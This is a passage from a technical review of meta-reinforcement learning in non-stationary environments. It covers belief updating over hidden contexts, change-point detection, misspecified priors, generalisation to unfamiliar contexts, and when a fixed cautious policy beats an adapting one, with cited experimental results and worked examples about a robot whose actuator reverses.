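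The same idea extends to more than two contexts. Ren, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution*, use the update

b′(i) ∝ p_i(x) × Σⱼ ρ(j → i) b(j),

where ρ(j → i) is the probability that context j changes to context i at the next step. They prove that the best policy needs only the current state and this belief.

Trained networks can come close to this kind of updating without an explicit formula. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks and transformers to predict sequences of zeros and ones. The probability of a one stayed constant between hidden change points, where it jumped to a new value. For two patterns of change points, the researchers could compute the best possible predictions exactly. On 10,000 test sequences of 256 symbols,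 the best network of each type nearly matched those predictions, though the simplest recurrent network had a slightly larger error on one pattern.

These networks had trained on sequences with changes. When a network trains only on constant contexts, discounting old evidence doesn't improve its performance, so training doesn't teach it to do so. The experiment also tested only prediction, so the networks took no actions that could affect what they observed next.

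### Changing a robot hand's environment in mid-task

OpenAI ran one of the earliest large tests of an agent's memory after a sudden change, using the robot hand described above. It trained and tested the recurrent policy in simulation, and varied the training conditions widely, such as the cube's size and the strength of gravity. In each of 10,000 trials, the hand had to flip the cube 50 times, and the researchers introduced a disturbance after the 10th and 30th flips.

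Without a disturbance, flips became faster as the hand gained experience, settling at about 4 seconds each, 1.6 seconds less than the first flip. The researchers then compared three disturbances:

- **Erased memory.** Flips became slower for a while, but the risk of failure stayed close to zero.
- **New physical conditions, with the old memory kept.** Flips slowed down again, and the hand failed more often than after a memory reset.
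- **A broken joint.** Failures jumped and then gradually declined, but the hand never quite caught up with one whose joint had been broken from the start.

The first two results fit the idea that a stale memory can be worse than none, since it leads to actions that suited the old conditions. They don't isolate the effect, because only the second disturbance also changed the conditions in the middle of a movement. A cleaner test would compare a hand that keeps its memory when the conditions change with one whose memory is erased at that moment.

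The researchers offered two explanations for the result with the broken joint. The memory might have stored information about the intact hand and failed to update it, or the comparison hand might have done better because it had at least ten more flips of experience with the fault. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show how the hand would cope with rapid changes, because the second disturbance came 20 flips, or roughly 1,000 control steps, after the first.

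### Estimating when the last change happened

Later methods include in the agent's belief the possibility that the context has changed. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context*, introduced SeCBAD for contexts that stay constant for a random period and then jump. SeCBAD estimates how many steps have passed since the last change and infers the context only from those steps, without needing a list of possible contexts.

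For every possible g, the method keeps a score that represents how well it explains the data. If the hazard rate is h, each new outcome x updates the scores as follows:

score(g + 1) ← score(g) × (1 − h) × p(x | the last g steps)

score(1) ← sum of all old scores × h × p(x | no earlier data).

Dividing by the total turns the scores into probabilities. As long as the old context predicts outcomes well, the first line makes a long g more probable. After a change, the old data predict outcomes badly, and a short g soon becomes more probable. The agent then drops the evidence from before the change all at once, however much it has collected. In practice, SeCBAD uses only the most probable g when it acts.

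Chen and colleagues compared SeCBAD with VariBAD, a standard recurrent agent, and a method in which the context evolves from one step to the next. In five simulated tasks, a four-legged robot or Half-Cheetah had to follow a target direction, speed or position that changed during the episode. SeCBAD earned the most reward. The recurrent agent and the evolving-context method did fairly well when a single step could reveal the target, but fell behind when the agent needed several steps to identify it.

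In one test, the researchers lengthened the episodes from 100 to 500 steps while keeping the average time in each context constant. SeCBAD's reward per step barely changed, but VariBAD's declined as the number of context changes per episode grew. They attribute this to VariBAD's training, in which the decoder has to predict the whole trajectory from the belief at one moment. If an episode has n contexts, only about 1/n of the outcomes belong to the current one, so the belief tends towards an average of all the contexts. The problem therefore starts before deployment if VariBAD is trained on changing contexts without modification.

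SeCBAD also did well on a simulated video-call task, where the agent sets the data rate for a connection whose capacity keeps changing. It performed almost as well as an agent that could see the true network conditions. But during training, SeCBAD uses noisy measurements of the hidden context from the simulator, which a real system may not provide. Its new contexts also come from a fixed prior distribution, so it addresses when contexts change more than how much they differ from those in training.

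### A recurrent agent that learned only an average

The experiments by Ren and colleagues include a close relative of the reversed actuator. A cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, while an unseen switch sometimes reverses the effect of every command during the episode. The researchers compared agents that used their belief update with three alternatives. The table gives average returns for a reversal and for a milder fault that halves the effect of each command:

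| Agent | Commands reversed | Commands at half strength |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm that observes the true context | 84.5 | 86.9 |
| Same algorithm with the belief update | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| Method that expects a constant context within each episode | 3.5 | 49.6 |
| Recurrent network that has to learn its own belief | −0.2 | 67.0 |

The agent with the belief update did as well as the one that was given the true context. When the commands were reversed, the method designed for a constant context failed because it adapted too slowly and often misidentified the mode.

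The recurrent network's failure is more surprising, since in principle it could have learned the right update. Ren and colleagues found that its output was nearly the same average signal in every experiment, with no real estimate of the current mode. Such a signal can be good enough when commands lose half their strength, because pushing in the same direction still works. Their own method also found only one meaningful context in that test, yet it still solved the task. When commands reverse, the right action in one mode is the wrong one in the other, so the agent can't reliably choose between them from an average.

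The belief update depends on a good model of each context and on knowing roughly how many there are, though setting the maximum number too high did little harm in tests. In two harder simulations, the method did somewhat worse than an agent given the true context but better than one without it. For a drone that had to climb steadily despite changes in motor strength, the return was 28.4 with the belief, 36.1 with the true context and −0.8 with neither.

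### Predicting how the context will evolve

If changes follow a pattern, an agent can try to predict them. *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WISDOM, which estimates the context from each transition. It then uses a wavelet transform to split the series of estimates into slow trends and rapid variations, filters out some of the rapid variation as noise, and recombines what remains into a new series of estimates for the policy. WISDOM is also trained to predict the next estimate.

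Wang and colleagues tested WISDOM on eight robot-arm tasks in which the target position changed about every 60 steps, with six random seeds. The table shows the final success rates on two of the tasks and the average over all eight:

| Method | Unlocking a door | Closing a door | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISDOM | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| COREP, which uses a graph of causes | 68% | 100% | 84% |
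| SeCBAD | 12% | 89% | 69% |
| PEARL | 10% | 89% | 66% |
| SAC, with no inference of context | 2% | 100% | 66% |
| RL² | 6% | 82% | 64% |
| TRIO, which tracks the context with a statistical model | 4% | 0% | 12% |
| CEMRL, which sorts contexts into groups | 4% | 0% | 7% |

SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did as well on average as PEARL here. In tasks such as closing a door, one fixed behaviour evidently works for many target positions, so an agent can score well without following changes. Unlocking a door is a better test, because nearly every method without a good model of the changes failed at it.

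An unsuitable model of change can also be worse than none. TRIO and CEMRL both try to model how the context varies, but they did far worse than SAC, which has no such model. Wang and colleagues suggest that CEMRL struggled to fit so many different targets into a few groups, and that TRIO depended on a difficult choice of statistical model. SeCBAD, which did so well in its own tests, had trouble recognising changes from rewards that already fluctuated a lot. Most methods did worse when changes were more frequent, although WISDOM's results remained steady.

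### When old evidence becomes useful again

Discarding everything from before a change isn't always right, as with a replay buffer. Run and Ding define the value of an item in an agent's history as the difference it makes to expected reward in the current context. By this measure, an old item can be useful and a recent one harmful.

Old evidence is most misleading when it looks convincing. After the rewards change, the record of a very successful episode shows the wrong behaviour, and a network that has learned to imitate successful episodes may copy it. If the commands change meaning, the agent may have the right plan but carry it out with the wrong actions. A longer record can make both problems worse because the additional outdated examples may outweigh the few new ones.

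An agent uses its history both to infer which context it is in now and to learn what each context is like. Readings from before a reversal soon lose their value for the first purpose but can stay useful indefinitely for the second. For example, a delivery robot that has learned how its motors respond on ice should stop assuming ice when it reaches dry ground, but it should keep what it learned for the next winter.

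Run and Ding therefore recommend testing agents both where they should ignore old evidence and where they should retrieve it. Many common tests check neither, since they typically give the agent a new task with an empty memory and measure its average return. The robot that assumes a constant actuator would pass such a test easily. Starting with equal odds on both modes and receiving average readings, it would identify the mode in about three steps and earn 0.99 per step over a 200-step episode. If the actuator reversed halfway through a 400-step episode, this robot's average would fall to about zero, while the robot with h = 1/200 would still earn about 0.96 per step.

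The average return over a long run can also hide a slow recovery. Suppose the actuator works normally for 200 steps, then stays reversed for the remaining 9,800. The robot that assumes a constant context would earn about 0.96 per step, despite driving the wrong way for 200 steps in a row, during which a real machine might crash.

Run and Ding propose measuring recovery as the number of steps after a change until the agent's average performance returns to a chosen fraction of the best possible. To test whether old evidence causes a delay, an experimenter can vary the amount of experience from before the change while keeping the amount after it constant. Another test is to delete all experience from before the change. If the agent then recovers much faster, it had the right policy but was relying on old evidence.

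### Does training on changing contexts solve the problem?

Training an agent in environments that change removes the assumption of a constant context, and the results for SeCBAD and WISDOM show that this can work. But exposure to change isn't always enough, since the recurrent agent on the cart-pole task never learned a useful belief. The agent also learns to expect a particular rate or pattern of change, which may differ from what it meets later.

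The actuator example shows what a wrong rate costs. The table gives the belief's behaviour for different assumed hazard rates, again with average readings. The last column is the chance that a single misleading reading makes the robot switch to the cautious policy although nothing has changed:

| Assumed hazard rate | Probability of the correct mode after a long constant period | Readings to reach even odds after a reversal | Chance of needless caution per reading |
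|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 93% | 4 | 8% |
| 1/200 | 99.2% | 8 | About 0.01% |
| 1/2,000 | 99.9% | 13 | Practically zero |
| 0 | Approaches 100% | As many as before the reversal | Falls towards zero |

If the actuator never changes, a robot that assumes a change rate of 1/20 loses about 0.04 reward per step to needless caution, and more when it gets several misleading readings in a row. At an assumed rate of 1/200, the loss is negligible. Underestimating the rate by a factor of ten adds only about five steps to the delay, so it is a much less serious mistake than assuming that change is impossible.

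SeCBAD's results agree with this. Chen and colleagues compared a prior that assumed a 1/80 chance of change at every step with a more accurate one based on simulated changes. Performance differed little because the new observations were informative enough to outweigh the prior. The assumed rate matters more when the evidence is weaker. Glaze and colleagues found that detecting changes quickly conflicts most with holding a steady belief when each observation carries little information.

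Networks can also learn more specific patterns than how often changes occur. In experiments by Genewein and colleagues, when changes came at regular intervals, the networks learned to predict exactly when the next would occur. The learned timing would become misleading if the interval changed. When the researchers tested networks on a different pattern of random changes from the one in training, the predictions were no longer optimal. For one training pattern, the predictions of the networks that had learned it best seemed to worsen most after the switch. Networks trained on 256-symbol sequences also became less accurate on sequences of up to 4,096 symbols, although they didn't fail completely.

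An agent could train on many rates of change and estimate the current one as it goes. People can do this to some extent. In an experiment by Glaze and colleagues, volunteers judged which of two hidden sources had produced each point on a screen. They weren't told how often the source switched, but their choices adapted, imperfectly, to the true rate. Estimating the rate is hard partly because the evidence for it comes from the changes themselves. At a hazard rate of 1/200, an agent sees only about five changes in 1,000 steps, so even if it recognises every one, its estimate is uncertain by nearly half.

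## What happens when a context is unlike those seen in training

In the calculations so far, the robot's belief covered two actuator modes, and the true mode was always one of them. Now suppose the actuator jams, which never happened in training. The agent can fail in three ways, each with its own remedy.

The agent may give the true context almost no prior probability, and it then needs many observations to correct its belief. If the robot's prior for the true mode is one in a million, it needs about 14 nats of evidence to reach even odds, which takes about 28 readings when d = 1. With a dwell time of 40 steps, most of the context has passed by then. If the prior is exactly zero, no number of readings can raise the probability.

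The agent may also mistake the new context for a familiar one, with high confidence. Suppose a robot's readings average 0 in normal mode, 1 in reversed mode and 3 during a jam. If the robot knows only the first two modes, each reading x adds x − 0.5 to its log-odds for reversed mode. The average increase is 2.5 during a jam, five times as much as during a real reversal. After four readings in a jam, the robot favours reversed mode by about 22,000 to 1.

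The readings fit reversed mode badly, since they average two standard deviations too high. But a belief only shows how likely each listed context is relative to the others, and scaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes any sign that none of the contexts fits. A neural encoder can make the same mistake, because it was trained only to describe familiar contexts. One safeguard is to check how well the best context predicts the readings in absolute terms, as Alegre and colleagues' agent does with its extra sum for unknown contexts.

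An agent may also identify the context correctly but have no suitable behaviour for it. For example, a robot may recognise that its actuator has jammed when all of its policies rely on the actuator moving. A network that takes the context as an input will still produce some action, but the robot never tried that action with a jammed actuator during training.

All three failures lower the reward, so an experimenter can't tell from the reward alone which one occurred. To find out, the experimenter can give the agent the true context. If performance recovers, the problem was in the belief or the encoder; otherwise, the policy needs more training.

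### What a wrong prior can cost

*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) derives a limit on the loss from a wrong prior. Its main example is Thompson sampling, in which the agent at every step draws one context at random from its belief, takes the action that would be best in that context, and updates the belief. PEARL is similar but draws only once per episode.

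The environment draws a context from the true prior P and keeps it constant for H steps. One agent starts with P as its prior, and another starts with a different prior P′. Their expected total rewards, R(P) and R(P′), satisfy

|R(P) − R(P′)| ≤ 2H²εB.

Here B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions in a context. The total variation distance ε is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of contexts under P and P′. If 3% of contexts are actually reversals but the agent assumes 1%, and the rest are normal mode in both cases, ε is 0.02.

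The bound contains H² because the probability that the two runs diverge and the loss after they diverge can each grow in proportion to H. At any step, the two agents' beliefs differ by at most 2ε on average over the histories that occur under the true prior, so the wrong prior changes the action at that step with probability at most 2ε. Over H steps, the probability that the runs ever diverge is at most 2Hε. A run that has diverged can lose up to B per step, or HB in total, so the expected loss is at most 2H²εB.

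For H = 100, B = 1 and ε = 0.001, the agent loses at most 20 of a possible 100. Simchowitz and colleagues also constructed priors for which the loss is about H²ε/2, or 5 here, so any general bound must grow at least as fast as the square of H. Their construction needs far more actions than steps. The upper bound and the loss in their construction are both n times as large for an agent that draws n contexts at each step and takes the action that looks best in any of them.

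The bound becomes uninformative when ε reaches 1/(2H), because it then allows a loss of HB, and no agent can lose more than that. This threshold is 5% for a run of 10 steps, 0.5% for 100 steps and 0.05% for 1,000 steps. If training left out 0.5% of the contexts that the agent will meet in runs of 100 steps, the bound guarantees nothing. If all the contexts are new, ε is 1.

The bound is also an average over contexts, so an agent that meets a jam once in 1,000 runs may have a small average loss even if it fails completely in every jam.

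The prior matters less in very long runs. It only has to give the true environment some nonzero probability, however small, because evidence eventually outweighs the prior. This condition is known as a "grain of truth". Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this is little help to a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a visitor leaves. It is also little help to a controller whose context will soon change.

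An agent can learn its prior from earlier episodes, but learning it accurately takes many of them. In the two standard settings that Simchowitz and colleagues analysed, the number of episodes that guarantees an error of ε grows as 1/ε². The bound is useful only when ε is below 1/(2H), where H is the horizon, so a horizon ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many episodes. Those episodes must also come from the distribution that the agent will meet later, because more data from a different distribution only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong prior.

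The prior also needs to capture how the rewards of different actions are correlated. In a simulation with six actions, the rewards of the first three tended to rise and fall together, as did those of the last three. An agent that learned only the average reward of each action levelled off well below one that started with the true prior. An agent that also learned the correlations came close to the one with the true prior after 5,000 episodes of exploration.

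### Opposite modes and a single-peaked prior

A prior of the wrong shape can cause trouble even if every context occurred in training. The reversed actuator is an example of what Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, call actuator inversion. They define it as

P(s′ | s, a, c) = P₀(s′ | s, c × a),

where P₀ gives the normal transition probabilities and c is +1 or −1. If c changes sign, the best action usually does too.

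During training, VariBAD and PEARL penalise the encoder when its distribution for the context variable z differs from a fixed prior, normally a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation 1. If the encoder's distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

Suppose the encoder represents normal mode by values around +μ and reversed mode by values around −μ, and the policy switches direction at zero. With σ = 0.5, the numbers are:

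| Centres of the two modes | Penalty in nats | Chance that z has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| +2 and −2 | 2.3 | 0.003% |
| +1 and −1 | 0.8 | 2.3% |
| +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.4 | 16% |

The penalty pulls the two modes towards zero, where the prior is highest but z represents neither mode. The closer they get, the more often noise pushes z across the boundary between them. A small error in z usually leads to a slightly wrong action when the context is friction or mass, but here it leads to the opposite action. At a 16% error rate, the robot's average reward falls from 1 to 0.68 per step.

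How close the modes end up depends on the weight of the penalty, because the encoder also has to predict the environment well, and that favours keeping them apart.

Benad and colleagues designed an agent without such a prior. An encoder summarises a short window of recent transitions in eight numbers. A hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for other networks, turns these numbers into the weights of a small module called an adapter. The agent inserts the same adapter weights into its prediction model, policy and value network. Only prediction errors, not the reward signal, train the encoder and hypernetwork.

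The adapter can multiply the policy's internal signals by a matrix that depends on the context z, so a change of context can directly reverse an action. A standard network that receives z as an extra input adds weighted inputs and sets negative sums to zero. Its output is therefore made of straight pieces, and it can't exactly reproduce even a simple product such as s × z over a range of values. It can approximate the product with many pieces, but Benad and colleagues argue that this makes it more sensitive to noise in z near the boundaries between pieces.

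They trained each agent in 20 contexts and tested it without further learning in 20 new contexts within the training ranges and 20 outside them, with ten random seeds. In some environments, only quantities such as gravity, friction or motor strength varied, and one policy could do well throughout. In most of the others, the contexts required conflicting actions because the actuators were reversed or swapped. The table gives average scores over all three sets of contexts, scaled so that 0 and 1 are fixed lower and upper reference values:

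| Agent | One policy can do well | Contexts conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Single policy with no information about the context | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Policy with the true context as an extra input | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Separate hypernetworks with the true context | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Recurrent agent | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Learned encoder, no Gaussian prior | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Learned encoder with a Gaussian prior | 0.76 | 0.73 |
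| Shared hypernetwork | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The shared hypernetwork outperformed the other agents where contexts conflicted, even though two of them received the true context. It scored 11.5% higher across all environments, in contexts outside the training ranges, than the policy with the true context as an extra input.

The results only partly support the argument against the Gaussian prior. Where contexts conflicted, adding the prior to the learned encoder barely changed the average score (0.72 without it, 0.73 with it), so other parts of the new design must account for much of the gain. Benad and colleagues do report that VariBAD failed on two of the simpler tasks, as their argument predicts.

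The new encoder captured less information about the full context than simpler versions did. In a task where both the mass and the direction of the actuator varied, its encodings were separate for the two directions but overlapped for different masses. This did no harm because one policy could handle the different masses. But an encoder that discards information that was unimportant in training could miss that information in a new context where it matters.

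The "outside" contexts in this test were also only partly new. Their masses or lengths were unfamiliar, but the agent had trained with the actuator working in both directions, so it had to recognise a familiar mode in a somewhat different body. The tests didn't include a jam, which would be a new kind of context. The context stayed constant throughout each episode, and Benad and colleagues warn that errors in the prediction model could impair adaptation when conditions change rapidly.

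### Whether the agent can learn the new context eventually

If the agent has no suitable behaviour, it has to learn some. A learning algorithm is consistent if, given unlimited data from any task, it eventually finds the right solution. Researchers usually call MAML consistent because it keeps adapting by gradient descent. RL² and VariBAD are inconsistent in their standard form, because their weights are fixed after training and nothing guarantees that their memories can represent an unfamiliar task. Researchers use the term loosely, since deep reinforcement learning algorithms are rarely proven to find the best policy.

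Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested whether the distinction matters in practice. They measured each agent's improvement on a new task relative to that of an agent that learned the task from scratch:

score = (R_adapted − R_untrained) / (R_scratch − R_untrained).

A score of 1 means the adapted agent did as well as one trained from scratch, 0 means it did only as well as an untrained network, and a negative score means it did worse than the untrained network.

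In the navigation task, the agent started at the centre of a circle and had to find a goal on its edge. It trained with goals on one quarter of the circle and faced goals on another quarter in the test. In the sparse version, it received no reward until it came close to the goal. Other tests required Half-Cheetah to run at a new range of speeds, or to run as far as possible after training to hold a set speed. The hardest switched between Half-Cheetah and a four-legged ant. The table gives average scores, with three seeds:

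| Method | Navigation | Sparse navigation | New speeds | Speed to distance | Cheetah and ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², continued training | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, continued training | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

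With fixed weights, RL² and VariBAD mostly failed, and in navigation they did worse than an untrained network. When Xiong and colleagues kept training all parts of these agents by gradient descent on the new task, both improved greatly, and VariBAD matched or beat MAML on four of the five tests.

MAML's failure at sparse navigation shows that consistency isn't enough. The agent kept searching the part of the circle where the training goals had been, so it never received a reward. Its gradients therefore stayed at zero and its weights never changed. VariBAD with fixed weights, after training with goals on the left, still followed a fixed path to the left when the goal was on the right. Once its weights began to change, it started to wander and sometimes found the goal, though largely by luck. Xiong and colleagues suggest that updates to its prediction and value networks changed its behaviour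 enough to cause some exploration, even without any reward.

The agents also adapted slowly. They had between 2 million and 10 million steps to learn each new task. In navigation, 2 million steps is 20,000 episodes, whereas a fixed-weight agent adapts to a familiar goal within a few episodes. In most navigation tests, RL² and VariBAD took longer to reach their best performance than an agent starting from scratch, so their earlier training slowed them down.

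A Half-Cheetah agent learned a new range of speeds faster than a new agent would when that range was closer to its old range than to standing still. For example, training at speeds of 1 to 2 helped it learn speeds of 2 to 3.

The agent also has to start updating its weights at the right time. If it never updates them, it can't learn an unfamiliar task. But when Xiong and colleagues kept the updates running on familiar tasks, performance sometimes dipped, especially in sparse navigation. Ideally, the agent would rely on its memory in familiar contexts and update its weights only in unfamiliar ones.

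An agent can be highly confident in an unfamiliar context, as in the jammed actuator example. Prediction error is a better sign of unfamiliarity than low confidence, but even a large error doesn't identify which new behaviour the agent should learn. To find that behaviour, the agent may have to explore states it learned to avoid during training.

### New tasks that also switch quickly

Xiong and colleagues gave their agents plenty of time in each new task. *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation (OSAKA)* (2020) combines unfamiliar tasks with fast switching, but in supervised learning. A program learns to label images and receives the correct label after each prediction. It first trains on one family of tasks, then faces a stream of old and new tasks with no marked boundaries. At each step, the task stays the same with probability 0.98 or 0.90, so a task lasts 50 or 10 steps on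 average. The score is the average accuracy over the whole stream, including the mistakes made while adapting.

In one experiment, the program learned to recognise characters from certain alphabets. Half of the later tasks used these alphabets, a quarter used a new alphabet, and a quarter required the program to identify the font instead of the character. The font tasks used the same kind of image but required a different answer, much as a reversed actuator requires a different action in the same state.

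MAML took a quick gradient step in each task and later returned to its starting weights. Fine-tuning simply kept updating a trained network with Adam. The third method, Continual-MAML, combines the two:

1. It takes a quick gradient step from its starting weights and checks whether the result fits the latest data much better than its current weights do.
2. If not, it assumes that the task is the same and continues to fine-tune its current weights.
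3. If so, it assumes that the task has changed. It then updates the starting weights themselves, by a larger amount when the error is large, and adapts from there.

The table gives accuracy over 20 runs. Each task had four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | Old alphabets, dwell time 50 | Old alphabets, dwell time 10 | Fonts, dwell time 50 | Fonts, dwell time 10 |
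|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 70% | 27% | 53% | 26% |
| MAML | 90% | 86% | 38% | 40% |
| Continual-MAML | 93% | 85% | 72% | 59% |

With 50 steps per task, fine-tuning beat MAML on the unfamiliar font tasks, because its weight changes could build up while MAML kept returning to starting weights that suited character recognition. When tasks changed faster, with 10 steps each, fine-tuning was barely better than guessing, even on the old alphabets. MAML's accuracy hardly depended on how quickly the tasks changed, but it was poor on fonts at both speeds.

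Meta-learning therefore works better than fine-tuning when the task is familiar and there is little time to adapt, but it can do worse when the task is new and there is time to learn it. According to the paper, the fine-tuned network also received a form of meta-training, so the comparison is mainly between ways of adapting after deployment. Xiong and colleagues instead compare meta-learning with learning from scratch, and they don't test an agent that had ordinary training on many tasks before fine-tuning.

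Continual-MAML beat both methods on fonts, but it still lost 13 percentage points when switching was faster. Part of this loss is unavoidable because the first prediction after a switch comes before any evidence of the change. With a dwell time of 10, these first predictions make up a tenth of the total.

In a second experiment with photographs, Continual-MAML's overall accuracy was 69% with a dwell time of 50, compared with 59% for MAML. With a dwell time of 10, its accuracy fell to 53% and varied widely between runs, while MAML reached 60%. A version of Continual-MAML that didn't detect task boundaries also reached about 60%, so detection probably wasn't worthwhile when tasks were so short.

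A reinforcement learning agent faces a harder problem than these programs because it learns only how the action it took turned out, whereas an image's label gives the right answer whatever the program guessed. The agents that never looked on the other side of the circle would not have had this difficulty if someone had shown them where the goal was.

### The same rules in a different room

Even when nothing needs relearning, an agent may fail to recognise that its knowledge still applies. Mesbah and Wu (2026) tested this in *Before We Adapt* with world models, which are learned models that predict the result of each action. They distinguish an environment's rules, such as what each action does, from its physical setting, such as the position of a room and its obstacles. If only the setting changes, the agent should be able to reuse its world model without further learning.

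Their environment is a grid of rooms, each 13 cells wide. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward one cell, and it stays in place if something blocks the way. These rules are the same everywhere. Mesbah and Wu trained two agents that use world models, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, for 100,000 steps in one room, with six seeds each. They then froze the agents and measured how well each model predicted a single step in the other rooms, using

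G = log₁₀(error in the new room / average error in the training room).

A value of 1 means that the error is ten times as large as in training.

Every agent observed the direction it faced. Some also observed their position on the whole grid, some observed the distance to the nearest obstacle on each side, and some observed both. Errors grew in the new rooms for agents given positions, especially in the rooms furthest outside the range of coordinates seen in training. Errors stayed much more stable for agents given distances, and the results for agents given both were in between.

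The rooms differed in both position and layout, so Mesbah and Wu changed each separately. In one control, they moved the training room 26 or 39 cells sideways and left everything inside it unchanged. Agents that observed positions still made larger errors, and the errors increased with distance.

A world model doesn't automatically learn that "forward" means the same thing everywhere. The training room covered only about a twelfth of the coordinate range on each axis, so the network had no examples from other coordinates. But distances look the same after the move, so the new room is familiar without extra training.

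In the layout control, an agent that observes only its position can't see that an obstacle has moved, so it can't predict the resulting collision, however well it has learned the rules. Its errors there don't necessarily mean that it failed to reuse what it knew.

Mesbah and Wu also trained simple classifiers in the first room to read the agent's direction from TD-MPC's internal representation, then applied them unchanged in the other rooms. The classifiers sometimes failed there, so even the encoding of direction could depend on the room.

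The study measures one-step prediction error rather than reward, and the size of an error doesn't determine how much it affects the agent's choice of action. The results still complicate the use of prediction error to detect unfamiliar contexts. Moving the room made the observations unfamiliar and increased the error, but the rules were unchanged. A detector based on prediction error could therefore trigger relearning when the agent's existing knowledge still applies.

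### Whether broader training makes every context familiar

One possible remedy is to train on so many contexts that none remain unfamiliar, and some evidence supports it. Xiong and colleagues continued training VariBAD on goals from a new quarter of the circle. It scored 0.79 in sparse navigation when they used many goals and 0.29 when they used only one. The scores use different baselines, so they aren't strictly comparable, but Xiong and colleagues suggest that more varied experience helped the agent learn to infer its context.

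Adding more possible contexts doesn't necessarily slow the agent down much. If N contexts are initially equally likely, identifying the right one takes roughly ln(N) nats of evidence. At 0.5 nats per step, that is about 14 steps for a thousand contexts and 28 for a million. Contexts that are hard to tell apart take longer, but confusing them often does little harm if they call for similar behaviour. It can do serious harm if they need opposite actions.

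A bigger problem is that training can cover only a small fraction of the possible contexts. If an environment has ten independent properties with ten possible values each, there are ten billion combinations, and a million training contexts cover only 0.01% of them. The agent has to generalise to the rest. Varying each property during training can make this easier, and the shared hypernetwork performed fairly well outside its training ranges after training on only 20 contexts. But varying ten properties doesn't prepare the agent for changes in an eleventh that its designers didn't think to include.

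DeepMind's Adaptive Agent is the best-known attempt to train a meta-reinforcement learning agent on a broad range of tasks, and Hoppmann and Scholz present it as a representative large-scale generalist agent. It adapts through memory. Its training includes distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, and an automated curriculum, in which a program selects tasks as training proceeds. A curriculum can make learning more efficient, but it also changes how often the agent practises each kind of task. The agent may therefore learn a prior that does not match how often each kind occurs after deployment.

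Success on new tasks doesn't show that such an agent can handle any context. In the standard procedure that Hoppmann and Scholz formalise, designers set aside some tasks for testing, but these come from the same distribution as the training tasks. An agent could therefore solve thousands of new tasks without meeting an out-of-distribution context. Hoppmann and Scholz also caution that, without precise definitions and measures, it is hard to judge how far the abilities of large generalist agents amount to genuine meta-learning.

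A stricter test leaves a whole kind of change out of training. For the robot, designers could vary friction, payload and motor strength widely in training, but reverse the actuator only in the test. If the agent copes, it has learned something more general than the contexts it practised. They could then add reversals to its training and test it on a jam.

Better observations can sometimes prepare an agent for an unfamiliar context when broader training can't. In the grid of rooms, distance sensors made a distant room look like the training room, whereas an agent that observed positions would have needed training in many places. But an agent with better observations may no longer detect differences that matter. If the floor were slippery in only one room, an agent with only distance sensors would enter that room the same way it enters any other.

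## When a fixed cautious policy does better than an adapting one

An agent that can't identify its context in time may do better with a fixed cautious policy than by trying to adapt. In the actuator example, the cautious policy gets a reward of 0.5 per step, which is more than a robot gets if it often uses the policy for the wrong mode.

### Worst case, average case and adaptation

Write J_c(π) for the expected return of policy π in context c. Robust reinforcement learning starts with a set U of contexts and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

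π_robust = the π that maximises min J_c(π), with the minimum over all c in U.

Domain randomisation trains an agent in a simulator whose properties, such as friction and mass, vary at random between episodes. It maximises the average return over the distribution p of those properties:

π_random = the π that maximises E( J_c(π) ), with c drawn from p.

A policy that sees only the current state must act the same way in all contexts that look the same, whereas a meta-learned policy can use its history to tell them apart. So randomised training also produces an adapting agent if the network has a memory, as the network controlling OpenAI's robot hand did.

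The two objectives can select different policies. Suppose the actuator works normally in 90% of training episodes and is reversed in the rest. The policy for normal mode averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per step, so domain randomisation selects it over the cautious policy, even though it earns −1 per step whenever the actuator is reversed. The robust objective selects the cautious policy however rare reversals are. With these rewards, the cautious policy has the highest average only if each mode occurs at least a quarter of the time.

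### The break-even dwell time

Suppose the robot needs k steps to recognise each reversal, and each mode lasts L steps. It earns −1 for k steps and +1 for the remaining L − k, so its average reward is

1 − 2k/L.

This is more than 0.5 only if L is greater than 4k, that is, if the robot spends less than a quarter of its time in the wrong mode. With Lorden's formula for the delay and one false alarm in 10,000 steps, the break-even dwell time is about 8 steps for d = 3, 74 for d = 1, and 820 for d = 0.3.

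The finer approximation of the delay lowers the first two figures to about 60 and 460. Accepting a false alarm every 100 steps halves the delay for d = 1 but lowers the break-even dwell time only from 74 steps to 58, because the robot also loses time to the false alarms.

This calculation applies to a robot that always commits to one mode. A robot with a belief can also use the cautious policy while it is unsure. With an assumed hazard rate of 1/200, the robot described earlier drives the wrong way for about 6 steps after a reversal and moves cautiously for another 5. It loses about 14.5 in reward per reversal, compared with 37 for the robot that commits.

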